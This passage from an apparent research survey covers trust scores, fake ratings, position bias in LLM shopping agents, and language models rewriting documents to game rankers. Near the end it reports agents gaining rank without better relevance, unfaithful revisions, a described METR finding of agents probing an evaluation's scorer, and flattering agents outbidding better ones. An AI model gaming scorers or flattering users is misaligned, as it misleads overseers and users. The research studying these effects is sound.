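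The effect on scores also differed between networks. Among Ethereum agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points. The drop was 15.9 points for agents that offered a service, as one would expect if operators were promoting agents that could earn money. On BNB Smart Chain, removal raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. On Base, flagged raters had rated nearly all agents, including 98.5% of the rated agents that had no description file, which someone trying to attract customers would have little reason to promote.

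The share of raters that were fake is therefore uncertain, but clients could not have relied on the scores anyway, because false ratings were so cheap. One extra rating of 100 was enough to bring the typical agent's score to 90, and it cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum.

### Leaving the filtering to others

De Rossi and colleagues, who designed the standard, expected specialised services to compute trust scores outside the blockchain and never intended the raw average to serve as one. As CryptoSlate reports, the specification warns that summaries are open to Sybil attacks unless someone filters the raters, and a client that requests a summary must list the raters to include.

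Counting only raters the client already trusts is sound in principle, because fake accounts cannot influence such an asymmetric formula from outside. But the client has to know some raters first. Xiong and colleagues object that the services meant to assess raters have yet to emerge and would have to work with the same unreliable records. They did find one service, Helixa, that calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but only clients that use it benefit.

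Newer counts suggest that filtering would often leave no ratings. By the end of November 2026, Aspern, a company that analyses agents' blockchain activity, had read 911,582 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. A client that doesn't trust that rater has no feedback to use, and taking a median doesn't help when there is only one rating.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026, while Aspern counted 2,358,039 registrations at the end of November. The two figures may cover different networks, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

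### Proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. This would exclude raters that have never dealt with the agent, but it would also exclude clients of free services.

Proof of payment would not stop an operator from paying its own agent. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) explains that an operator keeps the money it moves between its own accounts, so each fake transaction costs only the network fee. If that fee is about the same as the fee for a rating on Base, proof of payment raises the cost of a fake rating from roughly a quarter of a cent to half a cent.

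A marketplace can raise the cost of fake ratings further by taking a commission. At 5%, a fake purchase of $100 costs the operator $5. But honest customers and sellers also pay the commission, and the operator can reduce it by making smaller purchases. The platform can counter this by giving more weight to ratings from larger purchases, though that would give rich clients more influence over the score.

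### Stakes and independent checks

A stake is a deposit that a rater loses if someone successfully disputes its rating. Suppose a false rating brings its author a gain of $g$, the stake is $S$, and a dispute succeeds with probability $p$. Lying then doesn't pay if

$$pS > g$$

Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70. If a false rating could capture that amount and one false rating in ten led to a successful dispute, the stake would have to exceed $7 to make false ratings unprofitable. Honest raters would have to lock up the same $7. If disputes wrongly succeeded against 1% of them, rating would cost them an average of $0.07, seven times the median x402 payment of $0.01, so few clients would bother to rate.

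A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum argued against building one bond mechanism into the standard, because it would not suit the wide range of agent uses. Stakes make more sense for expensive jobs, but they require someone to judge disputes.

Independent validation does not rely on clients' opinions. A validator can run the job again, or check a proof that the agent ran the right program. This works for calculations, but less well for advice or illustrations, which may have no single correct result. If agents choose their own validators, they may choose accomplices.

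Validation also takes time and money. One developer in the *ERC-8004* forum thread described a system that allows 24 to 48 hours for challenges before a result becomes final. Ramji and colleagues note that evaluation services may charge at least $1.00, a hundred times a typical payment. Checking one job in a hundred at that price would add an average of $0.01 per job, doubling the cost of a one-cent service.

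### AgentValve's limit on losses

AgentValve uses the idea behind maximum flow to decide whether a payment can go ahead. Agents extend limited trust to one another, measured in money. The buyer pays the seller directly, but only if paths of unused trust between them can cover the whole amount. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback, so two payments cannot rely on it at once.

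Positive feedback releases the reserved trust and adds new trust from the buyer to the seller, equal to the payment. Neutral feedback or a missed deadline only releases the reserved trust. Negative feedback destroys the trust along the paths that supported the payment.

Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest agent up to $10. Behind it are four fake accounts that trust one another up to $1,000. Every path from an honest buyer to any of the five dishonest accounts must use one of the two $10 links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk. In general, if $H$ is the set of honest agents, $A$ the set of dishonest ones, and $c_{ij}$ the trust that $i$ extends to $j$, the amount at risk at any moment is

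$$F \leq \sum_{i \in H,\; j \in A} c_{ij}$$

Adding accounts to $A$ doesn't raise this limit unless honest agents trust them. A new seller can get its first trust from one of several accounts that the system treats as honest, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that trust, so splitting $50 among a thousand fake sellers still buys only $50 of trust in total.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on artificial networks, adding up to 10,000 fake accounts. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simpler policies, which authorised payments according to the number or value of positive ratings, but did not change under AgentValve. The proof predicts this result because the tests held the trust from honest agents fixed. The tests show that the software enforces the limit, but they do not measure how much trust a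 skilled fraudster could gain.

The limit also applies only at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. For example, a seller could pay a $10 fee and do honest $10 jobs for ten different buyers. If all ten gave positive feedback, the seller would have $110 of trust and could take that much in payments and disappear. If buyers fail to recognise bad work before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the seller can cheat them again.

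Dishonest buyers can also do damage by making payments through paths between honest agents and then giving negative feedback. They must first pay honest sellers to get into the network. If no path has more than $k$ links, each dollar they pay lets them destroy at most $k-1$ dollars of trust between honest agents. Shorter paths reduce this damage but block more honest payments. Of 100 sample payments on the Ethereum network, AgentValve allowed 13 with a limit of two links and one path, 41 with six links and four paths, and 50 with ten links and eight paths. Another 44 were impossible at any setting because the network had too little trust. In a larger and denser artificial network, the loosest of these settings allowed every payment.

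On Ethereum, authorising a payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21, and over a path of eight links about $0.11 to $0.56. These fees are reasonable for a $50 purchase but far too high for a one-cent request.

### Rankings from payment histories

Anduin, a research project at the stablecoin company Circle, tries to rank sellers without ratings, deposits or a new kind of payment. Ramji and colleagues used 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers from March to August 2026.

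*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025), an earlier proposal, also treats payments as endorsements. It starts from accounts with known reputations and passes reputation along their payments, giving more weight to large and recent ones. Anduin instead starts from the buyer's own purchases. It looks for other customers of the sellers the buyer already uses, then for new sellers those customers have paid.

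Simple counts like these are easy to manipulate. An operator can make its own seller look popular by paying it from many accounts. If the count includes only customers who share a seller with the buyer, each fake account must also make a tiny payment to one of the buyer's known sellers. If the score depends on how much those customers spend, a single fake account can make one tiny payment to a known seller and a huge one to the operator's seller.

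With maximum flow, the operator must spend real money to raise its seller's score. Suppose a buyer has paid seller P $5 and seller Q $3. Another customer has paid P $4 and a new seller, N, $2. The path from the buyer to N runs through P and this customer, and the smallest payment along it is $2, so N scores 2. If a fake customer pays P one cent and the operator's own seller $1,000, that seller scores only 0.01. To overtake N, the operator must pay P more than $2, which P keeps. No new seller can score above 8, because the buyer has spent $8 in total.

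That ceiling can leave many sellers with the same score, so Ramji and colleagues developed two looser versions, one of which adds up the support from each customer separately. To test the rankings, they hid later payments and tried to predict which new seller each buyer would pay next. The most successful version ranked the right seller first for 23.6% of buyers, while ranking sellers by their number of customers did so for 3.7%. Manipulating it would cost an attacker 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for a ranking that counted shared customers.

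The test covered only 813 buyers, about 0.5% of the total. *Circle Anduin Research Tests Payment-Based Reputation* (Cryptured, 2026) notes that the test measured whether the rankings predicted purchases, not the quality of what was bought. A seller of poor work could rank highly if buyers failed to notice or kept paying automatically.

The cost estimate also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. An attacker could run one honest, popular service and use it to promote a dishonest one, since its payments to the honest service would come back to it. Refunds would weaken the defence in the same way. A single payment to a popular seller can also raise the attacker's score for many of that seller's customers, so the attacker doesn't have to pay separately to reach each one.

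### Trial jobs for newcomers

Anduin gives no rating to a seller that has no customers in common with the buyer. If buyers choose only rated sellers, a new agent cannot earn its first rating, however good it is. A platform can solve this by reserving some exposure for agents with little or no track record.

One method is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which *DRF* (2025), a framework for choosing among language-model agents, uses when it selects agents for tasks. The rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's score. In a standard form, an agent with an average rating of $m$ after $n$ jobs has the value

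$$m + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the number of jobs that all agents have done and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The agent with the highest value gets the next job, and agents with no ratings go first. As an agent does more jobs, its bonus shrinks and its average matters more.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, $c = 0.5$, and three agents have done 1,000 jobs in total.

| | Jobs | Average rating | Bonus | Value |
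|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| B | 95 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| C | 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.19 |

C gets the next job despite its low average, because five ratings are weak evidence of its quality. If its average stays at 0.60, it gets ten more jobs before its value falls below A's. If it has been unlucky and its average rises above 0.90, it can replace A as the usual choice. Collecting these extra ratings means that clients receive some poor work.

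If registering names is free, an operator whose agents do bad work could exploit the rule by registering a hundred names, collecting about fifteen jobs with each, and dropping them once the bonuses run out. A platform can limit the damage by reserving a fixed share of jobs for newcomers, say 5%, and assigning them at random. This caps clients' losses however many fakes appear, but the fakes still take jobs from honest newcomers. If 90 of 100 new agents are fake, the ten honest ones together get only 0.5% of all jobs.

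An entry fee could discourage the fakes if it exceeds what they can earn from trial jobs. An honest agent would pay the same fee but could recover it over a longer career. The fee would still exclude newcomers that cannot wait that long, the drawback that Friedman and Resnick identified.

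## How the order of a list steers the agents that choose from it

After a platform scores its sellers, it still has to decide which ones a buyer sees first. If the best sellers come first, the order can inform the buyer. It can also cause position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. When many agents follow the same list, they may all go to the same seller.

### Shopping from a shuffled page

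In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured position bias in a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products from real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products, randomly varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some badges such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories and asked agents to buy something suitable for a typical person.

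From the choices they estimated a utility $U_j$ for each product $j$, which adds up the effects of its place, badges, price, rating and reviews. The chance that an agent picks product $j$ is

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row adds 1.224 to its utility, which multiplies its odds of selection by $e^{1.224} = 3.4$. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of price subtracts 1.623 from utility. A seller whose product moves from the bottom row to the top could therefore multiply its price by $e^{1.224/1.623} = 2.13$ and still sell as often.

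The first three rows of the table show what the estimates imply for eight identical products, where an unbiased agent would choose each place 12.5% of the time. The other rows show the price rise that would cancel each advantage.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from the top row | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Most popular place | top row, second: 27% | top row, first: 37% | top row, third: 20% |
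| Least popular place | bottom row, first: 3% | bottom row, third: 4% | bottom row, second: 6% |
| Top row instead of bottom | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| 0.1 more stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

All three models chose products from the top row more often, but the best column differed between models, so no single position is best for every agent. A "Sponsored" label reduced sales about as much as a price increase of 9% to 17%. Advertising could still pay if it moved a product to the top row, at least with Claude and GPT-4.1.

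Position bias remained when the agents received a plain text list without a page or images. Claude's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times higher when the product was listed first rather than last. GPT-4.1's odds were 2.9 times higher, while Gemini was most likely to choose a product listed third.

On the web page, telling the agents to ignore position had little effect, except on Gemini, whose preference for the top row weakened. Adding that the user was price-sensitive worked better, probably because agents with a clear goal rely less on arbitrary cues such as position. It roughly halved the top-row effect for Claude and GPT-4.1 and gave Gemini a slight preference for the bottom row.

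Position bias can also change when a developer updates a model. With identical products, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview would have chosen from the top row 48% of the time, and the released version 64%. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share between the two versions, although neither its listing nor its competitors had changed. Even under the same model name, Gemini's preference for the top row grew between August and September 2025, while the other two models stayed stable.

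### Results with newer models

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels and showed them every choice in both orders. Five small or older models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, took the first option 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed a test for responding to the hotels rather than their order. The test was lenient, since a model could choose the first option up to 85% of the time and still pass.

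*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found much larger effects in May 2026, when agents chose between two software tools with identical descriptions. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini picked the first tool about 86% of the time. In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time. But order made no difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices when one tool didn't cover the region or language the task required.

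Two studies from October 2026 found weaker effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that a better place in the list was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models whose choices depended on price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, whose choices depended little on price. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, agents chose songs from shuffled lists. Most models chose about equally from every position, and humans showed more position bias than the models did.

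These results are compatible if order mainly settles choices between options that seem equally good. Order can also affect strong models' choices in harder comparisons. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare an original research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and they often chose the original in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases, even though it could recognise the flaw. Its explanation identified the flaw in 92% of the cases where it chose correctly in only one order.

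### The first offer

Agents can also favour whichever offer arrives first when sellers reply to a request separately. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid.

To test position bias, the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. GPT-4.1 and Gemini had shown position bias in ACES, so the difference in results probably comes from the task. In ACES the agents bought straight from the list, while here they used it to decide whom to contact.

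The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Depending on the model and market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of responding first as 10- to 30-fold, but in this case it was 4.5-fold.

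Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models. The closest recent result is in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), where the first price posted in a market influenced later offers from both buyers and sellers. That shows an effect on prices, but not that buyers choose the first seller.

Taking the first offer hurts the customer only when a later one would have been better. Suppose a fast seller charges $12 for a meal and a slower one charges $10 for the same meal, and agents accept the first offer 90% of the time. The slower seller makes only 10% of the sales. Cutting its price to $8 would not win over agents that have already paid its rival, but replying just before its rival would raise its share to 90%. Both sellers then have a reason to spend money on speed instead of better food or lower prices. If they become equally fast, neither has an advantage,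 but both still bear the cost. A seller that takes time to check its stock or tailor its offer also loses business.

### When the platform and sellers learn separately

A platform can profit from position bias by selling the best positions, and sellers can profit by bidding for them. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which the platform and sellers learned to do this without communicating. The market had six sellers of different quality, one platform and one shopping agent with fixed biases.

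Each seller chose how much to bid and how far to manipulate its product description to appeal to the agent. The platform chose how to rank the sellers, which one got a badge, and whether to display a decoy. A seller with quality $q$ and bid $b$, on a scale from 0 to 2, had the ranking score

$$(1-w)\,q + w\,\frac{b}{2}$$

where the platform set the weight $w$. With $w=0$ it ranked purely by quality, and with $w=1$ purely by bids. The platform earned a commission on the winning seller's bid.

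The platform and sellers learned by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from taking action $a$ in market conditions $s$. After earning profit $r$ and seeing the new conditions $s'$, it updated the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + 0.12\left[r + 0.9\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Each learner usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tried one at random. Affonso ran 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds and measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

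| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quality ranking, honest descriptions) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only (quality ranking) | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Affonso emphasises that the joint harm is more than double the sum of the two separate effects (17.4%). However, the platform-only result is hard to interpret because the sellers in that condition never bid. Under the published payoff rule, the platform therefore earned nothing whatever it did and had no profit to learn from. The harm when both sides learned does not depend on this comparison.

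In another test, Affonso fixed the weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. Their behaviour raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% at every weight tested up to 0.67, but reduced it by 69% when the platform ranked by bids alone (a weight of 1). The test included no weights between 0.67 and 1, so it does not show where the effect turns negative.

A simple explanation for the benefit to consumers under quality ranking is that the model makes descriptions more effective in prominent places, and quality ranking gives those places to the best sellers. If all six sellers manipulated as much as possible and none bid, the published formulas would give a consumer surplus of 0.336, close to the 0.333 in the simulation. If descriptions were equally effective everywhere, equal manipulation would cancel out and consumers would gain nothing. This explanation is simpler than Affonso's, which is that better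 sellers earn more per sale and can invest more in their descriptions. Under the payoff rule, manipulation doesn't reduce a seller's payoff, so sellers don't need higher earnings to do more of it.

The harm depends on how strongly position affects the agent's choices. In the simulation, the best seller's quality and price together give it a utility advantage of only 0.05 over the worst seller, while first place adds 1.30. Affonso justifies this large effect with the ACES finding that Claude Sonnet 4 would make 77% of its choices from the top row. But that figure applies to identical products, so it cannot show how position compares with quality and price. According to the ACES estimates, a rating a quarter of a star higher would outweigh a place in the top row for Claude, and an even smaller increase would be enough for the other two models.

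Weaker biases also caused harm in the simulations, but less. When the agent gave quality three times the weight and the biases equal weights, the harm beyond the sum of the separate effects fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. With an unbiased agent, it nearly disappeared. The simulation therefore shows how platforms and sellers could jointly exploit position bias, but not how much real customers would lose.

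### Crowding at the top of a list

An accurate list can cause harm too, if many agents follow it and the best supplier has limited capacity. Suppose 100 agents each need one job done today, and ten suppliers can each do ten jobs. A job from the top supplier is worth 10 points to the agent that requested it, and a job from any of the others is worth 9. All the agents see the same list and choose the top supplier, which turns 90 of them away. If those 90 have no time to try another supplier, total welfare is 100 points.

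| How agents choose | Jobs done | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the top supplier | 10 | 100 |
| Each chooses a supplier at random | 88 on average | 802 |
| The platform sends ten agents to each supplier | 100 | 910 |

Each choice looks sensible, because the list correctly ranks the best supplier first. But an agent that knew the others' choices would pick a different supplier, so it is not a Nash equilibrium for all of them to choose the top one. Agents may not see one another's choices in time, however, and agents that run on the same model may react in the same way. If they all switch to the second supplier to avoid crowding, total welfare falls to 90.

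If the agents chose one after another and could see which suppliers still had room, all 100 jobs would get done and welfare would be 910. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, analysed this kind of market. In their model, an item's value to an agent is

$$(1-\rho)\times\text{common quality} + \rho\times\text{personal fit}$$

where $\rho$ measures how much tastes differ. If every item can serve any number of agents, a public ranking by quality raises welfare by leading more agents to the best items. But if each item can serve only one agent, the ranking changes who gets the best items without changing average welfare. The theory therefore predicts no gain from a common ranking, and the loss in the example comes from agents wasting their only attempt.

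Personal recommendations can raise welfare even when capacity is limited, by helping agents find the items that suit them. Suppose each supplier in the example is an especially good match for ten of the clients, for whom its work is worth 2 extra points. With a common list and agents choosing in turn, about one client in ten would get a good match by chance, and the total would be 930 points. With personalised lists that led every client to its best match, the total would be 1,110. Clients might not keep this gain. In the version of the model where sellers set prices, sellers capture almost all of it unless they outnumber buyers.

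### Auctions instead of rankings

A platform can also let agents bid for each job. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the highest bidder pays its bid, answers the user's request and earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a request is its expected reward minus the cost of answering, so a good agent can afford to bid more. In Affonso's simulation, by contrast, bids bought prominence regardless of quality. In these auctions, the platform also doesn't need to know in advance which agent is best at which task.

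The main problem is that agents bid less than their true value to increase their profit. Suppose agent A values a request at 10 and bids 6, while agent B values it at 7 and bids 6.5. B wins, and the auction produces 7 points of value instead of 10. In the worst case, strategic bidding reduces expected welfare to $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible assignment would produce.

Trivedi and colleagues proved that competition improves this guarantee. If at least two agents always value the request at a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the expected highest value, the auction achieves at least

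$$\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)+\frac{\alpha}{e}$$

of the best possible welfare. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is about 82%. The guarantee is weaker if competition is less reliable. When a group of agents all reach 90% of the expected highest value at least 90% of the time, the bound is about 63% for a group of two, 74% for four and 84% for sixteen. An earlier result gives 86.5% if the agents' values are independent, and Trivedi and colleagues showed that this holds approximately if the values are nearly independent once the request is known.

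In simulated auctions with strategic bidders, using EmbedLLM, a dataset for matching requests to language models, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case. The bounds compare auctions with a perfect assignment, so they do not show how much better or worse a ranked list would be. They also assume that the reward accurately measures quality. If the reward comes from users' thumbs-up ratings, agents that flatter users could outbid agents that give better answers.

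### Remedies

Random order gives every seller the same chance of a high place over many searches, and Wang recommends it for tool registries. But it doesn't help an agent choose well. If three sellers offer quality of 9, 7 and 5, an agent that always takes the first option gets 9 from a list accurately ranked by quality, but only 7 on average from a random one. A platform could reduce this loss by shuffling only sellers with nearly equal scores. A buyer can also protect itself by having its agent choose twice, with the list reversed the second time, and looking more closely if the answers differ.

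Clearer information may also help. When one of two tools had a limit too small for the task but a description that praised it, GPT-5.4-nano favored whichever tool was listed second by 71 percentage points. With the limits in structured fields and no sales text, the gap fell to 20 points, and the model picked the capable tool 88% of the time instead of 49%.

To reduce the reward for speed, a platform could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. Sellers would gain nothing by replying early, but customers would have to wait. Showing more offers can also leave customers worse off. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. With only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the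 best possible result. These experiments did not vary the waiting time, but they suggest that agents should compare a few well-chosen offers.

Personalised lists address crowding by sending clients to different suppliers, but they make favouritism harder to detect, because a supplier that ranks low for one client may simply be a poor match. They also require information about each client's needs. A platform without that information can still remove suppliers from the list when they are full. In the crowding example, this would be enough to get all 100 jobs done if agents chose in turn.

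## What agents do to rise in a ranking

The order of a list affects sales, so sellers have a reason to change whatever determines their place in it. If a platform ranks sellers by the text of their listings, the easiest way to rise is often to rewrite that text. Website owners have long done this for search engines. A language model can do it after every change in the ranking, for as many products and searches as its operator likes.

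### Why authors copy the winner

Computer scientists study this behaviour as a repeated game. Several authors each publish a document, and a ranker orders the documents by how well they match a query, such as "running shoes for flat feet". Every author sees the order and can read its rivals' documents, but doesn't know the ranking formula. All the authors then revise their documents at the same time for the next round. In the simplest version, an author benefits only from ranking first.

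Many rankers penalise pages stuffed with search terms, so suppose a document's score rises with the share of its text about the query, peaks and then falls. Three documents devote 20%, 50% and 90% of their text to the query's topic, flat feet. The peak is at 60%, though the authors don't know this, and a document loses one point out of 100 for each percentage point away from it.

| | Share of text on the query | Score | Place |
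|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60 | 3 |
| B | 50% | 90 | 1 |
| C | 90% | 70 | 2 |

A doesn't see the scores. It also can't tell whether the peak lies above or below B's 50%, because for all it knows the score falls faster on one side than on the other. If the other two documents stay the same, A has three options:

- It can copy B, which gives it an even chance of first place wherever the peak is.
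- It can go above B, say to 60%. It then wins if the peak is at 60% or higher and loses if the peak is at 50% or lower.
- It can go below B, say to 40%, with the opposite result.

Going above or below the previous winner can turn a certain win into a certain loss if A guesses the wrong side. Copying the winner leaves A at most half a win short of the best it could have done. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) describes an earlier proof that copying the previous winner is an equilibrium for authors that aim to minimize this worst-case regret.

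C can reason the same way. If both copy B, all three documents give 50% of their text to the query, and each has a one-in-three chance of first place. The average score rises from 73 to 90, so the typical result matches the query better. But readers get three versions of one page, and nobody has written the page that would score 100.

### Several queries at once

Most documents compete for more than one query. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's model, each author divides its text among several queries and tries to rank first for as many as possible. The competition may then have no equilibrium, meaning that at least one author can always gain by rewriting.

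In a simple case, two authors compete on three queries, and the ranker always gives a higher score for more text on a query. If one author splits its text 40/30/30 across the queries, the other can write 0/50/50 and win two of them. The first can then win two by switching to 30/70/0. An author can always win two queries by writing nothing on the one its rival covers most and spreading the text it saves over the other two.

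The general result depends on the share of text $p$ at which the score peaks. With $n$ authors and a larger number of queries $m$, an equilibrium exists only if

$$p \leq \frac{1}{\lceil 2m/n - 1 \rceil}$$

where the brackets again mean rounding up. Two authors competing for three queries have an equilibrium only if the peak is at 50% or lower, and for six queries only if it is at 20% or lower. If there are at least as many authors as queries, an equilibrium always exists, because authors can specialise.

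Authors may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In the following example from Nachimovsky and Raiber, the peak is at 50% and the authors take turns making their best reply.

| Step | Author 1's split | Author 2's split | Queries won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30/40/0 | 20/30/50 | 2–1 |
| Author 2 rewrites | 30/40/0 | 40/50/10 | 0–3 |
| Author 1 rewrites | 50/30/20 | 40/50/10 | 2–1 |
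| Author 2 rewrites | 50/30/20 | 0/40/30 | 1–2 |

The last row matches the first, except that the authors have swapped roles and the queries are in reverse order. The same steps can therefore repeat forever, changing the documents without making them more useful.

AI agents that search on behalf of users could make this instability more common. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) notes that such agents can generate many versions of one question, and that more versions can prevent an equilibrium. The paper also reports that a language-model author was better at raising its document's rank when the ranker used the same model.

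### Language models as authors

Early experiments were slow to repeat because they used students as authors. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that uses language models instead. Each competition had 30 games, each with its own commercial query, four or five authors and 30 rounds. All the authors in a competition ran on the same small model, but each had a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. Their prompts included recent documents and rankings, along with an instruction to stay close to their original text.

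The documents became more alike as the rounds went on. With Gemma 2, by the end of a five-author game, only about half of the documents were distinct, and the rest were exact copies. Llama 3.1 copied less, especially when its prompt showed pairs of documents instead of whole ranked lists.

Mordo and colleagues conclude that language models copy winners more than people do. The difference in exact copying was small. Over seven rounds with four authors, the students' games averaged 3.8 distinct documents, compared with 3.75 and 3.6 for Llama with the two prompts. The models' documents were also more similar in wording, but authors that share a model would probably write similar text even without copying. Competitions between different models would help separate the effect of copying from that of sharing a model.

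Human judges rated the models' top-ranked documents 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3 for quality and the students' 2.05 to 2.15, although the students' were slightly more relevant. The models shared first place more evenly. The best student in each game won 2.6 times as often as chance would predict, and the best model won 1.4 times as often.

### Training an author on the ranker's feedback

An author can also learn a ranker's preferences through training. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained four small models on 450 queries and tested them on 50 others. For each training query, they took the documents that the ranker placed first and last, and trained the model to make the first more likely and the last less likely. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a document, the method minimises

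$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{last}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model responds. The model learns only from the order, as a real website owner would.

In the static version, the training documents were five revisions of one document, which the model wrote for the ranker to order. In the dynamic version, they came from five copies of the model competing over several rounds. The table shows how often the trained agent ranked first in new five-agent competitions, where the rate expected by chance is 20%.

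| Model | Training | Against other models | Against untrained copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Static | 29% | 58% |
| Mistral | Dynamic | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma | Dynamic | 34% | 54% |
| Qwen | Dynamic | 33% | 49% |
| Llama | Dynamic | 24% | 59% |

Dynamic training worked much better for Mistral, which suggests that the model learned how rivals respond as well as what the ranker ranks highly. But Mistral's 60% is far above the other models' results, and Llama only tied with its best rival when it faced other models. The trained Mistral kept an advantage under most rankers it had not trained on, but its win rate varied from 27% to 58% depending on the pair of rankers.

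Higher-ranked documents were not always more relevant to readers. In the first round, judges gave the trained Mistral's documents 2.73 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 1.83 for an untrained rival. By round 30 the rival had caught up. The dynamically trained agent scored 2.80 to its rival's 2.77 in competitions with other models, and 2.23 to 2.30 in those with untrained copies. But it still took first place in 66% and 72% of that round's games, respectively. Its lead must have come from something that improved its ranking but not the judges' scores, as Goodhart's law would predict.

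In a separate test, the agents made one round of revisions to documents from a student competition. The trained Mistral's documents rose in rank by 27% of the maximum possible, while the untrained version's fell by 36% of the maximum possible. The revisions were also scored for faithfulness, where 1 means that the original document supports the revision as well as it supports itself. The trained Mistral scored 0.41, compared with an average of 0.79 for the students. Gemma 2 27B, a larger model that was also untrained, scored 0.94 and its documents rose by 30%, so a capable model can raise a document's rank while staying close to the original.

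A lone agent with dynamic training changed its documents more from round to round than its untrained rivals. When more of the five agents were trained this way, their documents became more alike, and similarity rose over the rounds in every case. The number of trained agents made little difference to the ranker's scores. If all five agents are trained, each still wins 20% of rounds on average.

Agents with wider access may investigate the scoring system directly. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to act mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

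### How a ranker can preserve variety

Switching to another measure of relevance is unlikely to make documents less alike. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues tried three rankers in *CSP*, and the choice had little effect on how similar the documents became. All three scored each document separately, so a copy of the winner scored as well as the winner.

A ranker can instead score each document by how much it adds to those above it. Suppose the ranker in the flat-feet example fills the places in order and, after choosing the winner, subtracts up to 60 points from each remaining document for similarity to it. An exact copy loses all 60, and a document whose share of text differs from the winner's by 40 percentage points loses 36. If A copies B and C stays the same, A and B tie for first at 90. If ties go to the earlier document, B stays first, C comes second with 34 points, and A is still last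 with 30. Without that rule for ties, copying would still give A an even chance of first place.

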